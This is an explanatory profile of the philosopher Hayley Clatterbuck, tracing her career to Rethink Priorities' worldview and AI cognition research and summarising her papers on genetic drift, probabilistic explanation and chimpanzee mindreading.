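# Hayley Clatterbuck's career, from philosophy of biology to Rethink Priorities

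## Who is Hayley Clatterbuck, and what posts has she held?

Hayley Clatterbuck is an American philosopher who trained in the philosophy of biology and now works at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders and other decision-makers on how to do the most good. Philosophers of biology study the concepts and reasoning that biologists depend on. They ask, for instance, what it means for a trait to spread through a population by chance, or what would count as evidence that an animal thinks about others' thoughts.

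On her website, Clatterbuck describes her current interests as "largely in AI, ethics, and decision theory" and says she started out in biology and cognitive science. She still publishes on the older subjects. Her papers since 2022 include one on Darwin's argument against creationism and one on the philosopher David Hume, alongside work on how AI systems should handle risk.

### Madison, Rochester and Madison again

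Clatterbuck received a BA in philosophy from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln in 2008, then an MA in 2012 and a PhD in May 2015 from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Elliott Sober chaired her dissertation committee. He was president of the main international body for the philosophy of science from 2012 until 2015, according to Closer To Truth's *Elliott Sober*. He works mainly on the philosophy of evolutionary biology, including how biologists reconstruct the family tree of species and whether natural selection can act on whole groups, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Elliott Sober*. He is also interested in causality, probability and the role in science of parsimony, meaning the simplicity of a hypothesis or model. Probability and parsimony both became central to Clatterbuck's early papers.

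Clatterbuck's dissertation, listed in her 2018 CV as *Are Humans the Only Theorizers?*, concerned the "theory-theory" of human uniqueness, the proposal that an ability to form theories sets human minds apart. Larry Shapiro, Dan Hausman and Farid Masrour made up the rest of the committee. She had published three papers before her defense, two of them with Sober. One of those two, a 2013 paper on selection and chance in evolution, was also co-written with the geneticist Richard Lewontin.

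She taught a good deal as a graduate student at Wisconsin. In 2013 its College of Letters and Sciences made her a Teaching Fellow, its highest award for teaching assistants, and in 2015 she won a further prize that goes to fewer than 1% of the college's 1,300 graduate students. She also helped organise Madison's workshop on the philosophy of biology in 2010, 2012 and 2014.

The University of Rochester, in New York State, hired her as an assistant professor in 2015. Her courses there covered the philosophy of science, the philosophy of mind, and probability and decision, and in the autumn of 2016 she taught one on Darwin and religion with the biologist Allen Orr. She was also the philosophy department's placement director. In 2017 she won the article prize of *Studies in History and Philosophy of Biological and Biomedical Sciences*, which the journal awards to the best paper it has published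 by a young scholar over a two-year period. The winning article, "Darwin, Hume, Morgan, and the *verae causae* of psychology", had appeared in 2016 and dealt with the history of reasoning about animal minds. (*Verae causae*, or "true causes", are causes that we have independent grounds for thinking real.)

In 2020 she returned to Madison as an assistant professor, "to her great surprise", according to *Hayley Clatterbuck*, a notice the University of Wisconsin–Madison published when it promoted her to associate professor. The notice puts her time at Rochester at four years, which leaves some months between the two jobs unexplained. Michael Titelbaum, who chaired the philosophy department, wrote in it that "she helps us understand both animal minds and our own". The notice doesn't date the promotion, but it must have come between 2020 and June 2023, because by then Rethink Priorities was introducing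 her as an associate professor.

### Rethink Priorities and its philosophers

Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. Davis wrote in November 2025 that, when they founded it, too few organisations were doing the comparative analysis donors need to divide their money well. Most charities and most of their researchers work on one cause, but Rethink Priorities covers several, including animal welfare, global health and the risks of advanced AI. It tries to work out how money spent on one compares with the same sum spent on another. In *About us*, Rethink Priorities calls itself a "think-and-do tank" because it also helps new projects get started. It began with two people and had more than 60 staff by the time Davis became its sole chief executive.

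Much of Rethink Priorities' audience belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Comparing causes soon raises philosophical questions. Anyone comparing a campaign for better treatment of hens with a programme of malaria nets needs a view on how much a hen's suffering matters, which data on hens or nets can't provide.

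Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations Team*, an overview from early 2023, traces the group Clatterbuck joined back to an early project on invertebrates. Invertebrates vastly outnumber vertebrates, yet nearly all philanthropic spending on animals goes to vertebrates. That division is right if invertebrates lack sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, but if they are sentient, it would be right only by a remarkable coincidence. The researchers therefore listed observable traits that might indicate sentience and searched the scientific literature for evidence on each one.

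That work led to a further question, because two sentient animals could still differ in how well or badly their lives can go. Jason Schukraft, then a researcher at the organisation, took this up in a series of five posts. The Moral Weight Project built on his work, estimating these differences between species and developing a method for including them in cost-effectiveness calculations. After these projects and others on health metrics and moral uncertainty, Rethink Priorities formally launched the Worldview Investigations Team (WIT) in January 2023 to study the philosophical questions behind decisions on where to give. The team aimed to improve how the effective altruism movement allocates its resources.

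WIT is both a consultancy and a think tank. As a consultancy, it takes commissions. One major funder paid for a set of short studies of "worldview diversification", the practice of dividing a budget among several moral outlooks and then trying to do as well as possible within each. As a think tank, it chooses its own subjects, looking for those where its research seems likely to make the most difference to how people spend money. Its past work on sentience and welfare has made those subjects natural choices.

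In both cases, the team starts from a choice that a donor or organisation actually faces and works back to the philosophical question it depends on. "How should we make tradeoffs among the things that matter?" is too broad for anyone to settle. A narrower question is whether researchers can put numbers on the differences between human and animal welfare, and what would follow for spending if they could. Another concerns the common division of donors into three camps: those who put the far future first, those who care about people alive now, and those who care about people and animals alive now. The team suspected that this division leaves out at least one outlook, concern for the far future of animals as well as humans, and asked what would change if funders made room for it.

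When a question can't be answered, WIT can still run a sensitivity analysis, in which it varies an assumption and checks whether the recommended decision changes. If the decision stays the same, the donor can act without settling the question.

WIT publishes in academic journals only when that seems likely to inform later decisions, which is an unusual way to work for someone with a university career. In Rethink Priorities' *AMA* ("ask me anything"), a public question session from August 2024, one team member said that academics have strong incentives to answer only those questions they can answer in a fully defensible way, so progress on very large questions is slow. The member said that WIT instead accepts some questionable assumptions in order to get a provisional answer. Much of the team's writing goes straight to an online forum, so these answers can be wrong in ways that a referee would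 have caught.

### The first team

Rethink Priorities introduced WIT's members on 21 June 2023, in a post by Bob Fischer, who led the team. Fischer had joined the organisation in 2021 and had run the Moral Weight Project. He was an associate professor of philosophy at Texas State University and directed the Society for the Study of Ethics & Animals. Derek Shiller, another member, has a PhD in philosophy and had written on consciousness, probability and metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Before joining Rethink Priorities, he was the lead web developer at The Humane League, an animal protection charity.

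Three of the other members had quantitative backgrounds. Laura Duffy had a statistics degree from the University of Chicago. Arvo Muñoz Morán had studied economics at Oxford after mathematics and philosophy, and was still a research assistant at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. David Bernard was finishing an economics doctorate in Paris on forecasting and causal inference. The organisation had hired two programmers to speed up the release of the team's first large piece of software, a model for comparing the cost-effectiveness of different causes.

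Clatterbuck was the sixth member, with the title of philosophy researcher. Fischer's post described her as an associate professor at Wisconsin who had published on probability, evolutionary biology and animal minds, so she took up the new work while still holding the old post. Fischer had the same arrangement with Texas State. Those three subjects fitted the team's plans rather well: it meant to examine the moral weight of animals, the expected value of the future, and whether donors should prefer a good chance of making some difference to a small chance of making an enormous one. (The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.)

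By August 2024 the team's membership had changed to Clatterbuck, Fischer, Muñoz Morán, Shiller and David Moss, who also directs the organisation's survey research. They met as a group once or twice a week and spoke one to one more often. Most projects had a lead researcher, they said, "but everyone's fingerprints tend to be on everything". WIT reports therefore present the team's conclusions, which can be attributed to Clatterbuck individually only if she has defended them under her own name.

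Outside funders pay for this work. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders in effective altruism, granted a combined $2.1 million to WIT and several of Rethink Priorities' other programmes, according to its *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024). Davis put WIT's spending for 2025 at about $825,000, roughly a seventh of the organisation's total.

### Leaving Wisconsin

Clatterbuck left her position at Madison some time after the June 2023 announcement. She wrote on her website, as it stood in September 2025, that she had been an associate professor there "until recently" and had resigned. By then she was a senior researcher at WIT and was teaching classes at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

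Rethink Priorities' staff profile, *Hayley Clatterbuck*, still listed her as an associate professor at Wisconsin in April 2026. Her own statement is more reliable, since she is the one who resigned, and it is consistent with Rethink Priorities' notice for a public talk in February 2026, which introduced her as a visiting associate professor of philosophy at UCLA. The profile looks like an old text in which someone updated one job title and missed the other.

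Clatterbuck joined Rethink Priorities as a philosophy researcher, was a senior researcher by September 2025, and was listed as a senior research manager in both the February notice and the April 2026 staff list. Fischer was a senior research manager in 2023, but the 2026 list has him as a senior researcher, along with Shiller, Duffy and Muñoz Morán. Clatterbuck's rank does not by itself show that she now runs WIT. In March 2025, Rethink Priorities' director of worldview investigations was Moss.

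### The AI Cognition Initiative

She was promoted at about the time that part of WIT's work was named the AI Cognition Initiative. In August 2024 the team had said it would spend the coming months on a model to assess the probability of consciousness in digital systems. Davis announced the initiative in his November 2025 post as one of three new ventures, and listed its 2026 plans under worldview investigations. Some of those plans continued existing research on digital minds. The newer part was a technical project to measure how willing AI systems are to take risks, test whether this varies with the setting, and find ways to adjust it.

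On its website, the AI Cognition Initiative says it studies AI systems "as both moral agents and moral patients", meaning as things that can act rightly or wrongly and as things whose interests count for their own sake. The work on risk mostly concerns AI systems as agents, since a system that shares its user's values could still do great harm by taking too much risk on the user's behalf. Research on consciousness concerns them as patients, as does a smaller programme in which staff supervise early-career researchers who study whether AI systems can examine their own internal states and whether they have stable preferences and personalities.

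Rethink Priorities' appeal for donations, *AI Cognition Initiative*, argues that policymakers and developers are already making decisions about such systems with very little evidence, and that mistakes in either direction could be serious. An organisation asking for money has every reason to stress the stakes, but the worry resembles the one that started the work on invertebrates, where a donor could waste money on creatures that feel nothing or ignore enormous numbers of creatures that can feel.

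The team has also stayed largely the same. In *Digital Consciousness Model launch events* (2026), Clatterbuck, Shiller, Duffy and Muñoz Morán announced on behalf of the initiative that the model's first results would appear on 23 January 2026. All four had belonged to the original team of June 2023. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy hosted the launch, and Clatterbuck, Shiller and Muñoz Morán were the speakers for a longer public session on 10 February.

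## What did she argue about chance and explanation in evolution?

In *Selection never dominates drift (nor vice versa)* (2013), Clatterbuck, Sober and Lewontin held that natural selection and chance both cause evolution, but that there is no fact about which is the stronger cause when a single gene variant evolves in a single population. They argued that it makes no sense to say, as biologists often do, that one was "stronger" than the other in such a case.

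Natural selection is change in a population because some heritable traits help their bearers survive or reproduce. Genetic drift is change in the frequency of gene variants due to chance rather than differences in fitness. Clatterbuck (2014), in *Drift beyond Wright–Fisher*, illustrates drift with a field of six brown mice and four white mice. Lightning kills a white mouse, which raises the brown share of the population from 60% to 67%, even though brown fur doesn't protect against lightning. In a field of 60 brown and 40 white mice, the same strike would have raised the brown share only to 61%. Drift therefore tends to be more pronounced in small populations.

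### Is selection ever stronger than drift?

The usual comparison uses two quantities, the population size, N, and the selection coefficient, s. Strictly, N is the "effective" population size, because 10,000 animals, only some of which breed, may drift as much as an idealised population of 2,000. The selection coefficient measures the fitter variant's advantage. A value of 0.01 means, roughly, that each copy of the variant adds 1% to its bearer's expected number of offspring.

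The larger the product Ns, the more likely the fitter variant is to become more common. Many biologists go further and say that drift "dominates" when Ns is far below some threshold, such as ½, and that selection dominates when Ns is far above it. This usage is standard enough to appear in teaching material such as *A Visual Guide*, a biology lab's web page that puts the threshold at about 1.

Clatterbuck, Sober and Lewontin accepted Ns as a quantity and thought it very important to discover how its values vary across genes and populations. They objected to using it to judge which of two causes is stronger. Cigarettes and asbestos both cause lung cancer, but anyone who asks which is the stronger cause has to say how many cigarettes to compare with how many grams of asbestos. Comparing equal weights of carcinogen doesn't help, because an ounce of one may do more harm than an ounce of another.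 Even causes measured in the same unit may not be comparable in this way. Years of schooling and minutes of revision are both amounts of time, and both affect a mathematics result, but nobody would compare them by adding 30 minutes to each. Population size and selective advantage don't share a unit at all.

A formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura helps to show what is at stake. It gives the chance that a new variant, starting as a single copy, eventually spreads to the whole population:

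(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Each individual carries two copies of the gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies. A neutral variant, one with no effect on fitness, has a chance of 1/(2N). The figures below are illustrative, not data from real populations.

| N | Ns | Chance of spreading to everyone, s = 0.01 | Chance for a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 0.020 | 0.0005 |
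| 10 | 0.1 | about 0.060 | 0.05 |

The advantage multiplies the variant's chance by about 40 in the larger population and by 1.2 in the smaller one. These figures are enough to establish that selection makes more difference to a new variant when N is 1,000. This conclusion compares one cause across two populations, and the 2013 argument doesn't count against it.

They don't settle whether selection was stronger than drift *within* either population. By the usual rule selection dominates in the larger one, yet the favoured variant still dies out there by chance about 98 times in 100. The same variant is three times as likely to take over in the smaller population, where drift supposedly dominates, because it starts closer to takeover, as one copy in 20 rather than one in 2,000. The 2013 paper has a similar example, in which a tenfold cut in Ns triples the chance of complete takeover. This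 is consistent with the claim about Ns above, because that claim is about a variant becoming more common, which is a different outcome from taking over completely.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, proposed removing each cause in turn and seeing how much changes. In the population of 1,000, removing selection lowers the new variant's chance of taking over from 0.020 to 0.0005. To remove drift, suppose that the population is unlimited in size and the variant still starts at one copy in 2,000. It is then certain to take over, so drift lowered its chance by 98 percentage points, while selection raised it by only about two. If the same variant starts at half the population instead, selection raises its chance from 0.5 to almost 1, and drift barely lowers it. Selection now makes the larger difference, although N and s are the same. Someone could accept that the relative importance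 of selection and drift differs for every outcome and starting point, but Ns would not measure it.

Drift may make the fitter variant more common as easily as less common, so a rise in that variant doesn't show that selection was the stronger cause. The direction of change would show which was stronger if drift always opposed selection, as the two sides oppose each other in a tug-of-war.

Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology at Duke University, replied with Leonore Fleming in 2014 that drift sometimes does dominate. Brandon uses "drift" for the actual deviation from what fitness differences would lead us to expect, which makes it measurable. If selection alone should take a variant from 50% to 52%, and it reaches 60%, then eight of the ten points are drift. Biologists do measure such deviations, so the reply fits much of their practice. But it changes the comparison, because Clatterbuck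 and her coauthors were using "drift" for a causal property of the process. That property is the same in two populations with the same N and s, even if one reaches 52% and the other 60%. By Brandon's measure, drift would be absent in the first population and strong in the second.

### Is drift a cause at all?

The 2013 paper assumed that drift is a cause. Philosophers including Mohan Matthen, André Ariew and Denis Walsh deny this. On their "statistical" view, the real causes of evolution are the births and deaths of individual organisms, and drift is only the sampling error that arises whenever a chancy process has a limited number of trials. Clatterbuck addressed the dispute in a solo paper, *Drift beyond Wright–Fisher*, which appeared in print in 2015. She thought both sides had gone wrong by relying on a single model.

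That model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, works as follows:

1. Every member of a population of N produces a vast number of gametes (eggs or sperm), all of its own type.
2. One gamete, drawn at random from the pool, becomes a member of the next generation. The chance that it is of a given type equals that type's share among the parents.
3. The draw is repeated N times, each draw independent of the others, so the population stays the same size.
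4. The new generation produces gametes in its turn, and the process starts again.

If i of the N parents are of one type, the chance that j of their successors are of that type is C(N, j) × (i/N)^j × (1 − i/N)^(N−j), where C(N, j) is the number of ways of choosing j things from N. Clatterbuck explains this with an urn of six green balls and four red ones. Each of ten draws puts a copy of the drawn ball in a new urn and returns the original to the old one. The new urn has a 38% chance of holding at least seven green balls. With 60 green and 40 red balls and a hundred draws, the chance of at least 70 green is only about 2%.

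Defenders of drift as a cause had relied on experiments. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky kept some populations of fruit flies at about 4,000 and cut others to ten, with the same selection acting on all of them. The small populations ended up differing much more from one another. Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber argued in 2005 that this shows drift is a cause, because one thing causes another if changing the first in a controlled way systematically changes the second. Matthen and Ariew answered that the link between sample size and variability is mathematical. The proportion of heads tends to stray further from half in ten coin flips than in 4,000, and this can be worked out without an experiment.

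Clatterbuck thought this was a serious objection. To answer it, she needed a way to change drift without changing population size, and she found one in recent work by the mathematical biologists Ricky Der, Charles Epstein and Joshua Plotkin. They had shown that many models share the standard features of drift, including the same average outcome and variance, but make very different predictions.

Her main example is a model that Eldon and Wakeley proposed for Pacific oysters. Usually each individual leaves one offspring, but occasionally one randomly chosen individual's offspring replace a large part of the population. In the extreme version they replace all of it, about once every N generations. An urn of 60 green and 40 red balls then has a 0.006 chance of going all green in one step, compared with 0.6^100, or effectively zero, on the Wright–Fisher model. On the Wright–Fisher model, a new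 variant with a selective advantage of s = 0.01 has about a 2% chance of taking over, however large the population is. In the extreme oyster model, its chance approaches certainty as the replacements become rarer, because it has more time to spread between them.

In an imaginary population of ten oysters, 20 copies of a gene are split evenly between two neutral variants. On the Wright–Fisher model, the chance that either variant jumps to at least 80% in one generation is about 0.012. (Clatterbuck's paper gives 0.006, the chance for one variant alone.) If the environment changes so that more oysters die young, they might respond by producing far more gametes. If there is then a 1-in-20 chance that a single copy fills the whole next generation, the chance of such a jump rises to about 0.06. The population is the same size and neither variant is fitter, but drift has changed. Clatterbuck concluded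 that drift depends on causal facts about how the oysters live and breed as well as on their number.

She expected her opponents to say that the oyster result also follows mathematically once someone has written down the model. She answered that this is true of any mathematical model, and that we can determine which model fits a population only from causal facts. Those facts also improve explanations. If a variant took over a small oyster population in one generation, we understand more when we learn that high early mortality had made the oysters' family sizes very unequal.

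This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks that drift is only a matter of sample size. It is less effective against another of the statistical theorists' objections, that people only ever manipulate the lives of individual organisms. Clatterbuck responds that causes can exist at more than one level, so a fact about a population can be a cause even though it consists of facts about individual members. A reader who rejects higher-level causes altogether will still count only the breeding and deaths of individual oysters as causes.

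### Must a good explanation make its outcome likely?

Philosophers disagree about whether a 2% chance of taking over can explain why a new variant took over. Explanatory elitists think a good explanation shows that its outcome was highly probable, while egalitarians think a low probability can explain just as well. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, defended elitism from the practice of statistical physics. Physicists explain why a gas spreads through a room, for instance, by showing that this was overwhelmingly likely.

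Clatterbuck replied in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2020) that biology is a better test. In physics of this kind, the correct probability is usually very high, so it is hard to tell whether scientists valued a theory for giving high probabilities or correct ones. In evolutionary biology, the correct probability is often not high. She concluded that biologists had favoured theories that gave outcomes the correct probabilities, whether or not these were high. Suppose that 1,000 such variants arise and 20 take over. A theory that gave each variant a 90% chance of taking over would make each of the 20 successes more probable, but it would be a bad theory.

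An elitist can reasonably reply that the 2% figure explains the overall pattern, which is highly probable: with 1,000 independent variants, between 10 and 30 will take over about 98% of the time. Accepting a theory because the evidence supports it also differs from accepting it because it explains well, and correct probabilities may matter only for the former. Both points have some force against an argument from what scientists accepted. But biologists also ask why a particular variant took over in a particular population. The elitist must then say either that biologists have no good explanation or that the variant's low probability of taking over makes their explanation poorer.

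### A law of increasing diversity, and Darwin on design

Clatterbuck wrote her earliest paper on drift, *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law* (Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2012), with eight other philosophers at Madison. They criticized the principle that diversity and complexity increase on average where no forces or constraints act on them, which McShea and Brandon (2010) had proposed in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law* as biology's counterpart to the law of inertia. The group considered a population split evenly between two variants, with no mutation. Drift will eventually eliminate one variant, so diversity falls. McShea and Brandon had classed the lack of mutation as a constraint, which would put this case outside the law. But they had also classed mutation as a force, so no population could meet the law's conditions. The group preferred a law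 on which nothing changes when selection, drift, mutation and migration are all absent. In *Four solutions for four puzzles*, Brandon and McShea (2012) replied that their critics had misunderstood several crucial points of a radically new way of thinking about evolution.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, Darwin wrote about chance in several senses but seems to have had no concept of drift. Clatterbuck (2022), in *Darwin's Causal Argument Against Creationism*, reconstructs his answer to the botanist Asa Gray, who held that God guides evolution by supplying useful variations. Darwin pointed out that breeders can select for long beaks or short ones from the same stock of pigeons, which suggests that variations arise without regard to what is being selected. Clatterbuck adds a principle from modern causal reasoning that if two things are statistically independent,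 they probably have no common cause, so variation and selection probably have no single designer behind them. She grants that God could have guided a few crucial mutations, too few to show up in the statistics, and takes the argument to make design improbable rather than to disprove it. She still thinks it better than Darwin's earlier appeal to useless organs, which a creationist could always explain by supposing that God had some other purpose, such as beauty.

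## Can we tell whether a chimpanzee understands what others see and know?

While Clatterbuck was writing about drift, she also worked on mindreading, which means attributing mental states, such as seeing or believing, to another individual. Several of her papers concern whether any animals other than humans mindread. This is hard to find out because a chimpanzee can't say what it thinks, so researchers have only its behaviour to go on.

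In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello published one of the most influential attempts to answer this question. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room that held two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other, which lay behind a barrier. The researchers let the subordinate out slightly early, so that it had to choose before the dominant moved. Subordinates tended to go for the piece that the dominant couldn't see. They lost this preference when the barrier was transparent, so they weren't simply avoiding food in the open.

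The group's next experiments, from 2001, were about knowledge. The subordinate watched someone hide food and could see whether the dominant was watching too. Subordinates went for the food more readily if the dominant hadn't seen it hidden, or if someone had moved it while the dominant wasn't looking. They also got more food when the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched with one that hadn't.

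### The logical problem

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, two psychologists who study chimpanzees, didn't accept this as evidence of mindreading. A dominant that can see a banana also has a clear line from its eyes to the banana. The subordinate might follow a rule such as "leave food alone if a dominant has faced it with nothing in the way", without understanding that the dominant sees anything. That rule fits the 2000 results. If the subordinate also keeps track of which dominant faced the food, and where the food was at the time, the rule fits the 2001 results too.

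Better controls of the same kind won't remove the difficulty. Chimpanzees can't perceive one another's seeing directly, so even a mindreader has to infer it from cues, such as which way a head is turned. A behaviour-reader, an animal with no concepts of mental states, could respond to the same cues without making that inference. So every explanation that involves mindreading has a matching one that doesn't. Povinelli, Vonk and Derek Penn made this argument, which philosophers call the "logical problem".

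The sceptics also appealed to parsimony. Kristin Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, sets out the two hypotheses as Sober states them:

- **Mindreading:** dominant's behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind → subordinate's behaviour
- **Behaviour-reading:** dominant's behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → subordinate's behaviour

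A chimpanzee that reads minds needs everything that one that reads only behaviour needs, plus one more step. Povinelli and Vonk's "razor of silence" leaves out the extra step because the explanation works without it. This makes behaviour-reading the default without denying that the extra step exists.

### Sixteen links or eight

The psychologist Andrew Whiten had pointed out that an extra step can make the whole arrangement simpler by reducing the number of links. Suppose a subordinate responds to four cues: the dominant's head faces the food, its eyes are open, nothing blocks its view, and it was present when the food arrived. Suppose also that the subordinate can respond in four ways, by leaving the food, waiting, taking a detour, or grabbing the food and running. If every cue affects every response directly, there are 4 × 4 = 16 links. If the cues all feed into one intermediate state,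 "the dominant sees the food", and that state affects every response, there are only 4 + 4 = 8. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable.

| Cues | Responses | Direct links | Links through one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 9 |

The intermediate state doesn't reduce the number of links when there are few cues and responses. The arrangement with eight links also can't produce every pattern that the one with 16 can. With eight links, if open eyes matter twice as much as head direction for one response, they must matter twice as much for all of them.

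Statisticians have ways of deciding when a saving of this sort is worth a loss of fit. One is the Akaike information criterion, which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s. It gives a model the score

2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to the data when its parameters are set to fit them as well as possible. A lower score is better. The criterion penalises extra parameters because a very flexible model will fit accidents in the data as well as the real pattern, and the accidents won't recur.

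If the strength of each link counts as one parameter and the model with 16 links has a log-probability (ln L) of −100, its score is 32 + 200 = 232. If the model with eight links has a log-probability of −104, its score is 16 + 208 = 224, which is better despite its poorer fit. At −110, its score is 236, which is worse. To make up for its eight extra links, the larger model has to make the data about 3,000 times (e^8) as probable as the smaller model does.

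### Whose model has to be simple?

Sober used model selection criteria to support the mindreading hypothesis. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, he argues more broadly that parsimony "often is a guide to deciding what the world is like". Clatterbuck challenged both Sober, her former supervisor, and the sceptics in "Chimpanzee mindreading and the value of parsimonious mental models" (2015). According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), she argued that Sober's approach doesn't adequately answer the logical problem, but that the same criteria do yield an answer when applied to the chimpanzee's own mental model of behaviour.

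Sober describes a model that a scientist uses to predict what the subordinate will do, and the intermediate state is something in the subordinate's head. There is good reason to doubt that this is enough, because Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data, and when data are scarce, a simple false model can predict better than a complicated true one. A scientist might therefore do well to use the eight-link model even if the chimpanzee's brain contains all 16 links.

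Clatterbuck treats the model as the chimpanzee's own. The subordinate is trying to predict what the dominant will do, perhaps charge, threaten, guard the food or wander off, and it ascribes the intermediate state to the dominant. Like a scientist with a small, messy set of observations, the subordinate risks treating accidents as regularities if it learns all 16 links separately, which would make its next predictions worse. A model with one intermediate state should generalise better. The subordinate only needs to predict well, so the possibility that a model predicts well without being true matters much less to it than to the scientist.

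If Clatterbuck is right, a mindreader and a behaviour-reader with the same experience would make different predictions about new situations. The mindreader's predictions would usually be better, so natural selection could favour mindreading. The sceptics' argument, by contrast, suggests that mindreading is an extra step that makes no difference to behaviour.

Her argument also bears on a paradox that Whiten raised. In *Using causal models to think about mindreading* (2018), Clatterbuck quotes his view that mindreading models are "more economical of representational resources". If so, small-brained animals would seem to benefit most from them, yet the best candidates for mindreading are large-brained primates and corvids (the crow family). She suggests that the demanding part is arriving at the intermediate state, which means finding a hidden pattern in a great variety of behaviour. Similarly,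 scientific formulas are often easy to use but hard to discover.

### Objections to the 2015 argument

The Brains Blog published three commentaries on the 2015 paper, with replies from Clatterbuck. The philosophers Shannon Spaulding and Cameron Buckner wrote two of them. Vonk, one of the sceptics whose argument was under discussion, wrote the third, "Where Thought Experiments Fail in the Theory of Mind Debate".

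One difficulty is that an intermediate state needn't be about anything mental. A chimpanzee could use the same four cues to infer "the dominant has a clear line to the food", and make all four predictions from that. This also takes eight links, so Akaike's criterion can't distinguish it from "the dominant sees the food". In a separate paper, Buckner argues that the logical problem is a special case of a much older one about "distal content", or what makes an inner state about a distant thing rather than about the signs of that thing. For example, philosophers ask whether the inner state of a frog that snaps at flies represents flies or just small dark moving spots. Buckner adds that the two sides of the chimpanzee debate disagree about what it takes to represent something, and that they should either settle this or stop framing the question in terms of representation.

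Given this objection, the 2015 argument provides a reason to expect some animals to use a unifying state, but it doesn't settle whether that state is a concept of seeing. This will satisfy someone who thinks a concept of seeing is just a state with the right links to cues and predictions, but not a sceptic who thinks it must also involve grasping what seeing is like.

Clatterbuck herself raised further doubts in the 2018 chapter. She asked whether causal models, the arrow diagrams usually used in this debate, can represent mindreading properly, and how anyone could know which diagram matches a real animal's thinking. She concluded that model selection can show the advantages of having an intervening variable but doesn't provide a way to test for one.

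### The theoretician's dilemma

She looked for such a method in an older debate about science. In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel set out what he called the theoretician's dilemma. Scientists use theoretical terms such as "electron" to get from some observations to others. If a term succeeds in this, some law must connect the observations directly, and scientists could use that law instead. If it fails, they have no use for it, so theoretical terms are unnecessary either way.

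Clatterbuck (2018), in *The Logical Problem and the Theoretician's Dilemma*, points out that the logical problem closely resembles the theoretician's dilemma, with "sees the food" in place of "electron" and the behaviour rule in place of the direct law. Marta Halina had already made the same connection in her 2013 dissertation, *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Great Ape Social Cognition*, whose first chapter is titled "Moving Beyond the Theoretician's Dilemma".

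The resemblance is awkward for sceptics who use the logical problem against animals but also hold that theorising was the great innovation of the human lineage. If behaviour rules can always replace a theory, it is hard to see what our ancestors gained by theorising, or how any experiment could detect it, even in people. Clatterbuck examines two historical replies to the dilemma and argues that they suggest experiments to test whether other animals have theories.

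Hempel's own reply shows how that might work. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30 °C. A chemist who notices the smell and the solubility can infer that a lump is probably white phosphorus and so expect it to burn, without having seen anything with that smell catch fire. The theoretical term supports predictions that nobody could deduce from the observations alone.

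The same should hold for a chimpanzee. Suppose it comes across a fifth cue, such as an unfamiliar screen that turns out to block vision. With direct links it has to learn four new connections, one for each thing the dominant might do, but with an intermediate state it has to learn only one and can then make all four predictions immediately.

### Barriers and pointing

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had proposed a test of this sort in 1998 and was still recommending it in Heyes (2015). In this "goggles test", an animal first learns from its own experience whether it can see through a new object. It then watches another individual use an object that looks identical. No behavioural cue differs between the two cases, so the animal can't work out what to expect from a rule about how others behave.

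Chimpanzees have had mixed results. In early tests, they were no more likely to beg from a person in a see-through visor than from one in an opaque visor. In a study published in 2015, they were no more likely to follow the gaze of a person in a see-through mask than of one in an opaque mask. But when competing for food in the same study, they chose to steal from behind a screen they had found to be opaque rather than one they had seen through.

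In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles test with a test of false belief. They gave 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans) about five minutes with a cloth barrier. Some apes got an opaque barrier and others got one they could see through up close, but the two looked the same from a distance. The next day every ape watched the same video. An ape-like character called Kong hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. While the man was behind the barrier, Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back, he reached between the boxes for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked.

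An ape that knew the barrier was opaque should expect the man to search the first box, where he last saw the object, while an ape that had seen through the barrier should expect him to know that both boxes were empty. Apes in the opaque group looked longer at the first box, and the others looked at both about equally. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the groups about three times in 100.

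The evidence is fairly modest. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds, and the box they looked at first didn't depend on which barrier they had encountered. Kano and colleagues note that human studies of this kind also get more consistent results from total looking time. They take their result as support for mindreading, but acknowledge that the apes could have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight and then applied a rule they already had about lines of sight. The result counts against the simplest behaviour rules, which connect particular movements to particular outcomes. It fits an intermediate state like the one Clatterbuck described, but doesn't show whether that state is about seeing. Not every social animal passes the test, since *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports a failure.

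Halina's dissertation contains an experimental design that would test the line-of-sight explanation more strictly. It uses transparent barriers that distort size, and the ape has to anticipate which of two bananas a competitor will go for. The competitor has a clear line of sight to both bananas, so an ape that thinks only about lines of sight has no reason to expect the competitor to choose the one that merely looks bigger.

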